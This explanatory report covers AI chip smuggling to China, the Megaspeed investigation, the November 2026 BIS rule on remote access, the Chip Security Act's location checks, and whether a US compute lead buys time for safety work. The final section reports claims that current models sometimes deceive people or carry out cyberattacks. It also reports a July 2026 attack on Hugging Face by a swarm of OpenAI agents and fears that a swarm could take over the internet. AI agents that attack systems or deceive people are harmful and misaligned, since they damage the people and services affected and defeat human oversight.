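Nobody keeps a record of smuggled chips, so researchers infer the total from partial evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would provide about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Across the CNAS range, smuggling could be anything from a negligible part of China's compute to one of its main sources.

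Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators have found. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the US government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of chips. At $37,500 per chip, including its share of the server, $2 billion would buy about 53,000 chips. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced a case involving an alleged scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. President Trump announced on the same day that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

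The Commerce Department also claims that penalties have increased eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. That figure covers all kinds of export cases, and the department did not give the amounts behind it. More prosecutions and larger fines could mean that enforcement has improved, that smuggling has grown, or both.

### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed supplied computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). It was an official Nvidia cloud partner. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Megaspeed had used its relationship with Alibaba to gain that status. In 2024, Megaspeed borrowed money from Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise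 Solutions, through its own Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year.

Most of the official account comes from a joint statement that the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) issued in November 2026 to correct what they called inaccurate information. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. In the statement, the departments announced no charges against Megaspeed and did not specify which chips the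 case involved.

Singapore is investigating whether someone falsely declared the destination of servers that were sent to Malaysia and may have gone on to another country. Malaysia has opened its own inquiry. Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and complies with US export controls. It also says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025.

Some accounts suggest that Nvidia's ban did not stop Megaspeed from getting chips. Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the H200 approvals, says the company kept buying them after June 2025. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, reports that he also asked whether the ban covered subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix. The departments have not answered. A supplier's private ban is limited in any case, because other sellers may not know about it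 and have no duty to follow it.

On 23 November 2026 the US government added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply them. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS can list a company because of such a risk without proving a crime. Alibaba called Apex's listing a mistake, said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to contest the decision.

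McGuire argued that the listing would have "ZERO effect" on Megaspeed's purchases of AI chips because it did not invoke the foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to goods made abroad. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) adds that foreign-made chips could still reach Megaspeed only if no other US rule covered them. BIS has kept a separate foreign direct product rule that covers advanced chips worldwide, and since 19 November it has required licences for such chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. McGuire therefore probably overstates the gap, although invoking the foreign direct product rule in Megaspeed's listing would have removed doubt.

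### Why the government took so long

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not restrict it until November 2026. BIS agents interviewed the company's chief executive in June 2025. Investigators sometimes delay public action to avoid alerting a suspect, but that explains little of the delay after the interview.

Relations with China are a more likely reason. Commerce added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision, a period that began with the trade truce. Reuters had reported in June 2026 that the administration was also holding off on listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid angering Beijing. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

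Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce, saying that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed listed for months but "Commerce has the pen". The Treasury does not license chips or look after chip exporters, so it had little to lose by calling for tougher action. Commerce has to promote American exports as well as restrict them, and it would have been held responsible if a listing had damaged the truce. Bessent also asked whether Nvidia had known its customers well enough, which shifted attention to the company.

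According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, the New York Times reported that Lutnick had tried to weaken the restrictions on AI chip sales to China. It also reported that the operator of a data centre planned in Malaysia, expected to serve a large Chinese technology company, is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. The connection would give his family an interest in looser limits, but it does not show that he acted on that interest. The joint statement praised his work on the Megaspeed investigation.

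Nvidia earned money from Megaspeed's orders but risked much more if the government found that it had ignored warning signs. It stopped selling to Megaspeed about a month after the Commerce Department asked for its records. It has since set up a committee to oversee export compliance.

The case became a political crisis in November 2026, after news reports of a personal relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Some US officials reportedly suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the claim groundless, and the Attorney General said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned to his post on 23 November, the day of the Megaspeed listing. The rule on remote access also came within two weeks of his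 resignation. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's handling of the case.

### How renting became so large

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country "for an entity" headquartered in China. That wording clearly covered a Chinese company's own data centre in Singapore, but it did not expressly cover a Singaporean company's data centre that rented its chips to a Chinese one. BIS had also long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips.

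According to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank that assessed the B30A, estimated that rented chips abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Rented compute would have to rise from a third of the compute inside China to half of it during 2027, which the new rule makes less likely.

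Chinese companies use rented chips for some of their most demanding work. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, the companies might have rented the chips abroad or used smuggled ones.

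On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to settle whether the 2023 licence requirement for the most powerful chips still applied to Chinese-headquartered companies in countries such as Malaysia. Exporters had asked whether it had lapsed, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it to another part of the regulations and BIS had then stopped enforcing that rule. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the requirement remained in force because it predated the Diffusion Rule.

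The guidance dealt with exports for Chinese companies and did not mention rented computing power. It allowed "bona fide" data centre operators who otherwise followed the rules to keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) points out that BIS did not define "bona fide". An operator with Chinese tenants could reasonably conclude that it may continue for now, but that BIS might soon tell it to stop.

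### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule on remote access in mid-November. Unusually, its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect when BIS published it on 19 November, although ETV Bharat says it took effect immediately on 16 November. Goods already on their way could still be delivered under the old rules within 30 days.

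Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. BIS decides case by case and considers how well each country enforces its own controls. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month which chips it shipped, how many and to whom. BIS may add countries to the list. It has also threatened import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA.

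The second part requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere abroad gives Chinese-headquartered companies, or companies from other arms-embargoed countries, access to more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). That equals 758 H100s or five of Nvidia's GB200 racks. BIS counts connected data centres together if they operate as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a shared cluster over several buildings.

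The limit is low, but it slows developers with efficient methods more than it stops them. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have been 2.7 times the limit. With 757 chips, just below the limit, DeepSeek would have needed about five months to train V3, assuming the software worked equally well on a smaller cluster.

BIS also claims that the 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was a data centre's main remote user, with more than half of its compute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that anyone who broke this requirement should report themselves. The older test, as BIS now reads it, and the new one catch different arrangements:

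| Hypothetical data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Older test: over half | New test: over 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 4,000 (40%) | No licence needed | Licence needed (63 million) |
| 1,000 H100s | 600 (60%) | Licence needed | No licence needed (9.5 million) |
| 2,000 H100s | 600 (30%) | No licence needed | No licence needed (9.5 million) |

The new test also covers indirect arrangements. If a Thai company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the compute counts as Chinese. The same applies if a company rents compute and supplies its models to a Chinese customer, which could affect start-ups that have never thought of themselves as serving China.

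BIS requires chip sellers to obtain evidence that a data centre checks who owns and controls its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. Operators also have duties after delivery. A Malaysian company that lawfully imported chips to serve local banks needs a licence before it offers Chinese customers more computing power than the limit allows, because BIS treats the change in use as a new transfer. Many operators may find it cheaper to drop all their Chinese customers than to investigate each one.

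Operators that already supplied a "significant volume" of compute to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face export restrictions. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the term here, though the 12 million limit is a reasonable guide. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in 54 days, so a Chinese developer with enough rented chips could finish a training run before the deadline.

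BIS exempted computing power used only for systems that rank or recommend products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Online shops and social media companies can therefore keep some of their overseas capacity. The same chips could train a chatbot, so the exemption's reliability depends on how well the operator knows what its customer is doing.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced processors made at foreign factories. Holland & Knight warns that this part will disrupt Israeli designers too, because they cannot qualify for the simpler form of authorisation.

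### The Remote Access Security Act

It is uncertain whether BIS has the legal power to control rented compute. In 2025 Michael Lawler, a Republican member of the House, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of chips over a network. He told Congress that the existing rules on physical exports did not cover remote use. The House passed the bill, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. Unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

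WilmerHale points out that BIS itself had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A company challenging the rule could cite that support against BIS's current claim that it always had the power. BIS could answer that lawmakers often write bills to remove doubt. The rule is weakest where it requires operators who already own their chips to get a licence to keep selling a service. BIS has a stronger case when it requires a licence for a new shipment because of how the buyer will use the chips.

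This uncertainty makes it harder for operators to decide whether to report past arrangements to BIS. Reporting one means admitting to a violation under BIS's reading of the rule, which the courts might reject, but saying nothing risks a heavier penalty if BIS is right. Large companies with good lawyers can wait and challenge the rule, but a small operator that depends on Nvidia for its next delivery has more reason to accept BIS's reading.

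### Which cloud companies gain

American cloud companies gain most in the five newly controlled countries. If an American company and a Japanese one both build data centres in Malaysia, the American company's supplier files a monthly report, while the Japanese company's supplier has to apply for a licence and wait. That difference could decide which company a local customer chooses, even if the two are equally secure and neither has Chinese tenants.

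The exemption does not let American companies rent freely to Chinese ones. WilmerHale notes that the limit on remote access also covers data centres that American companies run abroad. But National Law Review reads the rule as leaving out data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. On that reading, a Chinese company could still rent a large cluster in Virginia without the licence it would need in Johor. Operators in the United States might gain some of the business that data centres abroad lose, unless other laws or their own caution prevent it.

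Local operators in Southeast Asia lose Chinese customers and face delays in buying chips for their other customers. Chinese cloud companies that serve customers abroad are also hurt, and have more reason to use Huawei's chips. DeepSeek already plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main platform for training its V5 model in 2027, according to Singh.

Supporters of the rule can reply that these losses are worth accepting to close a route that could have supplied a third of China's compute. They can also point out that a licence requirement is not a ban, since BIS reviews applications from both the five countries and data centres with Chinese customers case by case. The rule's effects will depend heavily on how quickly BIS processes these applications.

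The rule also makes operators spend more on finding out who owns their customers, but they gain no larger allowance of chips by protecting their customers' models from theft. The Diffusion Rule would have rewarded better security with larger allowances, but BIS has now removed its special authorisation for data centres.

### Watching a rented chip

A rented chip is in some ways easier to control than a sold one. The operator knows how many chips each customer uses and can cut off access the same day, whereas a chip inside China may stay in use for years. The Chinese army cannot take physical possession of a chip in Malaysia. Some people who worry about China's access to compute could therefore prefer renting to sales, especially since Chinese developers who rent Nvidia chips have less reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips.

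Operators know how many chips their customers use but much less about what they do with them. The company that pays may be acting for another, and an operator that inspected its customers' data closely would lose honest customers who value their privacy. Operators also earn money from large customers, so they have little reason to look for grounds to turn them away. Cutting off a customer does not undo past use. A developer that has trained a model can download the weights and run them on chips in its own country, so two months of access may be enough.

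The Megaspeed case shows that enforcement is slow compared with how quickly customers can use rented computing power. A Chinese customer could have finished many training runs between the start of the investigation and the listing. BIS also depends on foreign police. Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while it sought American help in tracing servers, but unnamed sources described limited cooperation from Washington, according to RedState. The November rule shifts some of BIS's work to chip sellers and data centres, which must check customers in advance. The monthly reports should also give BIS a better record of where American companies' chips go. However, BIS now has to review licence applications from five more countries and from data centres worldwide, as well as investigate violations.

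The rule could also encourage smuggling. As long as a Chinese developer could rent a Blackwell chip in Malaysia, it had little reason to pay three times the normal price for a smuggled one. If the rule closes that route, some of those customers will turn to Huawei, and others will offer smugglers more money. BIS would then have a greater need to locate chips already sold, which Congress hopes to address with the location checks in the Chip Security Act.

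## The Chip Security Act and checks on where chips are

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses a chip for a data centre in Malaysia, it has no routine way to check whether the chip is still there a month later. The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders have cleared for the annual defence bill, would make location checks compulsory. The most discussed method, which measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal, is cheap and relies largely on features that Nvidia's chips already have. The American chip industry still opposed the bill, partly because it feared that foreign customers would stop trusting its products.

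### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code that the manufacturer built into it, and sends the result back. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

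**Maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2**

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server this quickly is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Radio signals travel about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would assume the chip could be up to 1,500 km away, which still rules out Hainan and the mainland. The test has to be much stricter close to China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the border, so a chip there would have to reply to a local server in about a millisecond to show that it was not in China.

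The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance. Indirect cable routes, busy networks and the chip's own calculations add delay, so a chip 200 km away may seem 1,000 km away, but a distant chip cannot seem close. A fast reply therefore shows that a chip is not in China, while a slow one shows little about where it is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the method as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. GPS signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

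A smuggler could not fool the check by having a computer in Malaysia pass the server's messages to a chip in Shenzhen, because the detour of about 2,600 km each way would delay the reply by at least 26 milliseconds in fibre. Stealing the chip's private key would work, because the computer in Malaysia could then sign the replies itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

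The theft would also have to succeed many times. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, points out that the operator of a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

Signal delay does not reveal who is using a chip. Chips in Malaysia pass the test even if a Chinese company is renting them, and ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that renting abroad supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute. The method is also of little use before a chip is installed, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes, because a chip in a crate cannot respond to a server. This is a serious gap because smugglers usually import chips lawfully through a shell company in a third country, relabel them and ship them to China, according to Erich Grunewald, an IAPS researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification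 is the new export control battleground*. Such chips may never contact a landmark server, and investigators can notice the missing responses only if someone keeps a list of the chips that should be responding.

### Reporting, licensing and shutdown

Public arguments about the bill often confuse three features.

| Feature | What the chip does | If a smuggler disconnects it from the internet |
|---|---|---|
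| Location reporting | Answers signed challenges | It keeps working but stops answering |
| Licence to operate | Runs only while it holds a current signed permission | It slows or stops when the permission expires |
| Remote shutdown | Stops when it receives a command | It keeps working, because no command can reach it |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a licensing scheme that slows a chip to 1 percent of its normal speed when its licence expires. An authority can in effect shut a chip down by refusing to renew its licence, much as it could with a remote switch, and a smuggler cannot prevent this by disconnecting the chip from the network.

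The Chip Security Act, which deals with chips' location, would allow officials to learn that someone had diverted a chip but not to disable it, Infobae reports. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told Reuters in 2025 that he also planned to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a separate bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors.

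### What the bill requires

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. That text would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them.

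The Chip Security Act defines a chip security mechanism broadly enough to include software, hardware, and regular inspections or stocktaking at the buyer's site. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists legal attestations as another possibility under the committee's text. A draft submitted to the House Rules Committee also allows regular certifications by an American company or its subsidiaries. The Commerce Department would choose among these methods. If it accepted certifications alone, an exporter could comply largely through paperwork, so companies that dislike technical checks have reason to keep lobbying the department after the bill passes.

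In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, compares the committee's text with the original.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
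| Requirement to use the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the study |

If the bill became law in December 2026 on the later timetable, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027, and any stronger one could come as late as December 2030. Eastland reports that the bills changed very little in the final negotiations.

The reporting rule would partly solve the problem of chips that stop confirming their location. BIS would have to be told of every case in which a mechanism still couldn't confirm that a chip was where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. But the bill allows the Commerce Department to keep a central record of every exported chip's location and user without requiring it to. Without that record, officials would depend on sellers to notice these failures.

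A June 2026 amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026) would have the department look for ways to detect chips that had been illegally "diverted or accessed". The word "accessed" might bring remote use into the study. The amendment would also have the department develop incentives for companies to adopt the mechanisms. The other draft presents better checks as a way to allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Buyers would then gain by accepting checks, as they would have under the Diffusion Rule, but the draft states this as an aim and does not guarantee any particular number of chips.

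### Pings compared with inspections

In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the costs and benefits of physical inspections and signal-delay checks, which it calls ping-based checks. It found ping-based checks more cost-effective and concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) introduces the research as a response to smuggling that continues despite stronger enforcement.

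The difference arises because checking one more chip costs almost nothing once the servers are running, while each additional building needs another visit. In its first study, IAPS estimated that a software-only system with a few dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. A later IAPS estimate, cited by Transformer, was 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The highest figure is only about the price of 330 H200s. These estimates come from a think tank that favours the idea, and they leave out the work of investigating chips that fail to respond.

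Inspectors can find a chip that is switched off or has a stolen key. They also don't need to count everything. If they pick serial numbers at random from a large site's records, then

**Chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(chips checked)**

If a tenth of the chips are missing, checking 30 gives a 96 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If 1 percent are missing, it takes about 300 checks to get a similar chance. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise visits, so a dishonest operator could prepare. Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but IAPS warns that an operator could stage them or use AI to generate the footage.

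The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the Chip Security Act leaves out what the security mechanisms themselves would cost exporters, because the office does not count conditions attached to an export licence as obligations. The office expects BIS to need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. It puts the cost of new obligations on companies below $214 million a year, but that figure covers only requests for information from companies that need no licence.

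### Is the technology ready?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Its members, including Nvidia, would have to meet those requirements. But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that when he discussed technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

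Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection is weak evidence by itself. But he is a former physicist who has designed chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed in 2025 agreed that the technology was readily available. Researchers have also demonstrated delay checks on Nvidia's H100, using ordinary rented servers as landmarks. Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

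The industry association still has a point about testing. Engineers can build the system, but nobody has shown how well it works on a large scale against owners who want to defeat it. Alphabet owns its chips and has no reason to deceive itself, and the H100 demonstration did not test the system against a smuggler with months to attack the hardware. A trial in a few countries would provide that evidence, and the industry bodies that asked Congress for a feasibility review in July 2025 could have offered one.

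Some supporters have commercial interests too. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urges Congress to pass the bill, and GeoComply sells location checks.

### Security features that buyers may not trust

The hardware used to verify a chip's identity was designed to protect customers. A data-centre owner can use it to detect stolen or substituted chips, and Alphabet reportedly tracks its chips to guard against theft and other security breaches. Nvidia's H100 also has a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can hide a customer's code and data even from the machine's owner. This protection relies on keys inside the chip. If the bill led Nvidia to protect those keys better against people with physical access, companies that keep valuable model weights on rented chips would also get security that customers had not been willing to pay for.

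The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law fears that compulsory location checks would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that run on the chips. How serious these are depends on what the required feature can do. An attacker who broke into a simple location system could learn where chips were or falsify the records. A system that also collected power and network data could reveal more about customers' work. Ansari describes cooperative tests in which software identified AI training from such data with 95 percent accuracy. An attacker who gained control of a licensing system might be able to stop thousands of chips at once.

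Supporters reject comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in backdoor that let the American government read messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill explicitly forbids such backdoors. A delay check doesn't need to read what the chip is processing.

Buyers have to take much of this on trust, and China's government exploited that. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or "kill switches" and argued that building them in would be a mistake. Transformer reports that the proposed American tracking law appeared to have fuelled the Chinese concerns, although it would not have required backdoors or kill switches.

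Nvidia's argument is strong against remote shutdown, since a switch in every chip would be a valuable target for any hostile intelligence service, but it is much weaker against location checks. Nvidia had a commercial reason to treat the two together, because either could make foreign customers uneasy. Beijing had reason to encourage that unease, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Huawei's chips.

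Distrust can reduce sales even when it has no technical basis. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to check locations but argues that a government order would suggest growing American control over AI technology. Governments such as Indonesia's or Saudi Arabia's cannot easily inspect the inside of a chip, and they may remember that the US government cut off Anthropic's foreign users overnight. Lost trust would matter more once Huawei had enough chips to export in large numbers. Publishing the checking software and letting outside experts examine it would reduce distrust, as would sending the US government only a pass or fail for each chip.

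### Nvidia changes course

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool to help customers monitor their chips. The company confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip was in but would not discuss its use against smuggling. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, the software collects data such as power use, temperature and network delay. This is considerably more than a location check requires. The chip signs the data with a built-in certificate, and the software sends it to Nvidia for checking.

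On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the results will support Commerce Department audits and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free.

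Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, equal to about 1.7 percent of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. The new requirement applies to specialised AI cloud companies, so it does not cover a manufacturer or a shell company that buys chips for itself. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers that refuse.

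The tool had existed for a year, so technical readiness cannot explain the timing. Nvidia had little commercial reason to act sooner. It receives the same price for a chip whether the buyer keeps it or smuggles it into China, and some customers might have turned to AMD if Nvidia alone had demanded tracking. Authorities and journalists had found diverted chips, but in October 2026 Nvidia was still describing this diversion as insignificant.

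Doing nothing then became much riskier. Foster said the scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed had increased support for location checks in Congress, and BIS's rule on remote access had just given chip sellers more to check. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* points out that Nvidia announced its new policy the day before three House committees questioned Huang in private. By 3 December, CafeF was running headlines that said Huang had acknowledged that some chips were diverted to China.

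Nvidia had also just stopped its licensed shipments to China, so it had less to lose by offending Chinese buyers. With Congress close to requiring checks anyway, the company had a chance to make its own software the obvious way to comply. But BIS would then rely on evidence from a company that profits from the sales under investigation. An independent organisation could run the landmark servers and compare their results with Nvidia's.

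### What is ready and what needs years

Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. The ratings come from a review of published research, not new tests. The table shows the methods most relevant to export controls.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspections; analysis of trade records; cloud companies' usage and billing records |
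| Near-term engineering | Software-based delay checks; a register of chips |
| Needs research and development | Location hardware with strong protection against tampering; meters that count a chip's operations; built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Limits built into chips on how many can work together; training runs that need cryptographic approval from several governments |

The bill's one-year deadline is realistic for the first two rows. Changes to a chip's basic design usually take two or three years, according to Transformer. But Nvidia could add delay checks in as little as six months, according to one IAPS estimate, by updating the software that controls its existing chips. The update would not help find chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to install it.

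Meters and off-switches would need new hardware. One design in Ansari's review would spread 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each able to block part of its work. At up to 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about half a percent of an H100. The chip could spare that space, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that chips containing them would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in December 2026, these chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

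Ansari warns that this may be too late, because the plan depends on a few companies in friendly countries still making nearly all advanced chips. Export controls may shorten the time available by giving China more reason to build its own chip industry. They also create demand for the early research, since the same protected hardware used to detect smuggling could let governments check each other's compliance with a future agreement on AI. Ansari thinks chips used for that purpose need not be impossible to break into, as long as inspectors can detect tampering afterwards, as they do in nuclear inspections.

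## Whether a lead in compute buys time for safety

Location checks on chips could one day help governments enforce a slowdown in AI development, but only if someone is willing to slow down. Some supporters of export controls argue that the controls make American developers more willing to do so by giving them time for safety work. A simple model of a technology race supports part of this argument. In 2026 American developers paused work for safety, but the reasons they gave had little to do with China.

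### The argument in steps

The argument has three steps:

1. Controls limit China's compute, which widens the American lead.
2. A wider lead makes delay cheaper, because a developer can test its models for longer before a Chinese rival catches up.
3. Developers use the extra time to make their models safer.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the fullest case that a lead in compute buys time for safety. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he proposes denying China chips and chipmaking machines for a few years to give democratic countries a "buffer" they could use to build AI more carefully. He doesn't expect the buffer to last longer than that, because he thinks China will by then make its own chips. He had already argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational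 Awareness*, also warns that a tight race would force everyone to abandon caution, so each month of lead helps safety.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" and hoped only for slight moderation. He went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), where he wants developers to improve their models more slowly, though not to stop training. His reasons are that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

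Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei's essay also called for Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

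Amodei defends the third step by arguing that extra time is more useful now than it used to be. He says models in 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from a pause. Current models sometimes do these things, which lets researchers study the causes. He believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

Suppose American and Chinese developers progress at the same pace, with the Americans seven months ahead, and the Americans then slow to three-quarters of that pace. They lose three months of lead each year, so China catches up after 28 months. At full speed, the Americans would have made the same progress in 21 months. Slowing down therefore gives them seven extra months for safety work, the same length as the lead they gave up.

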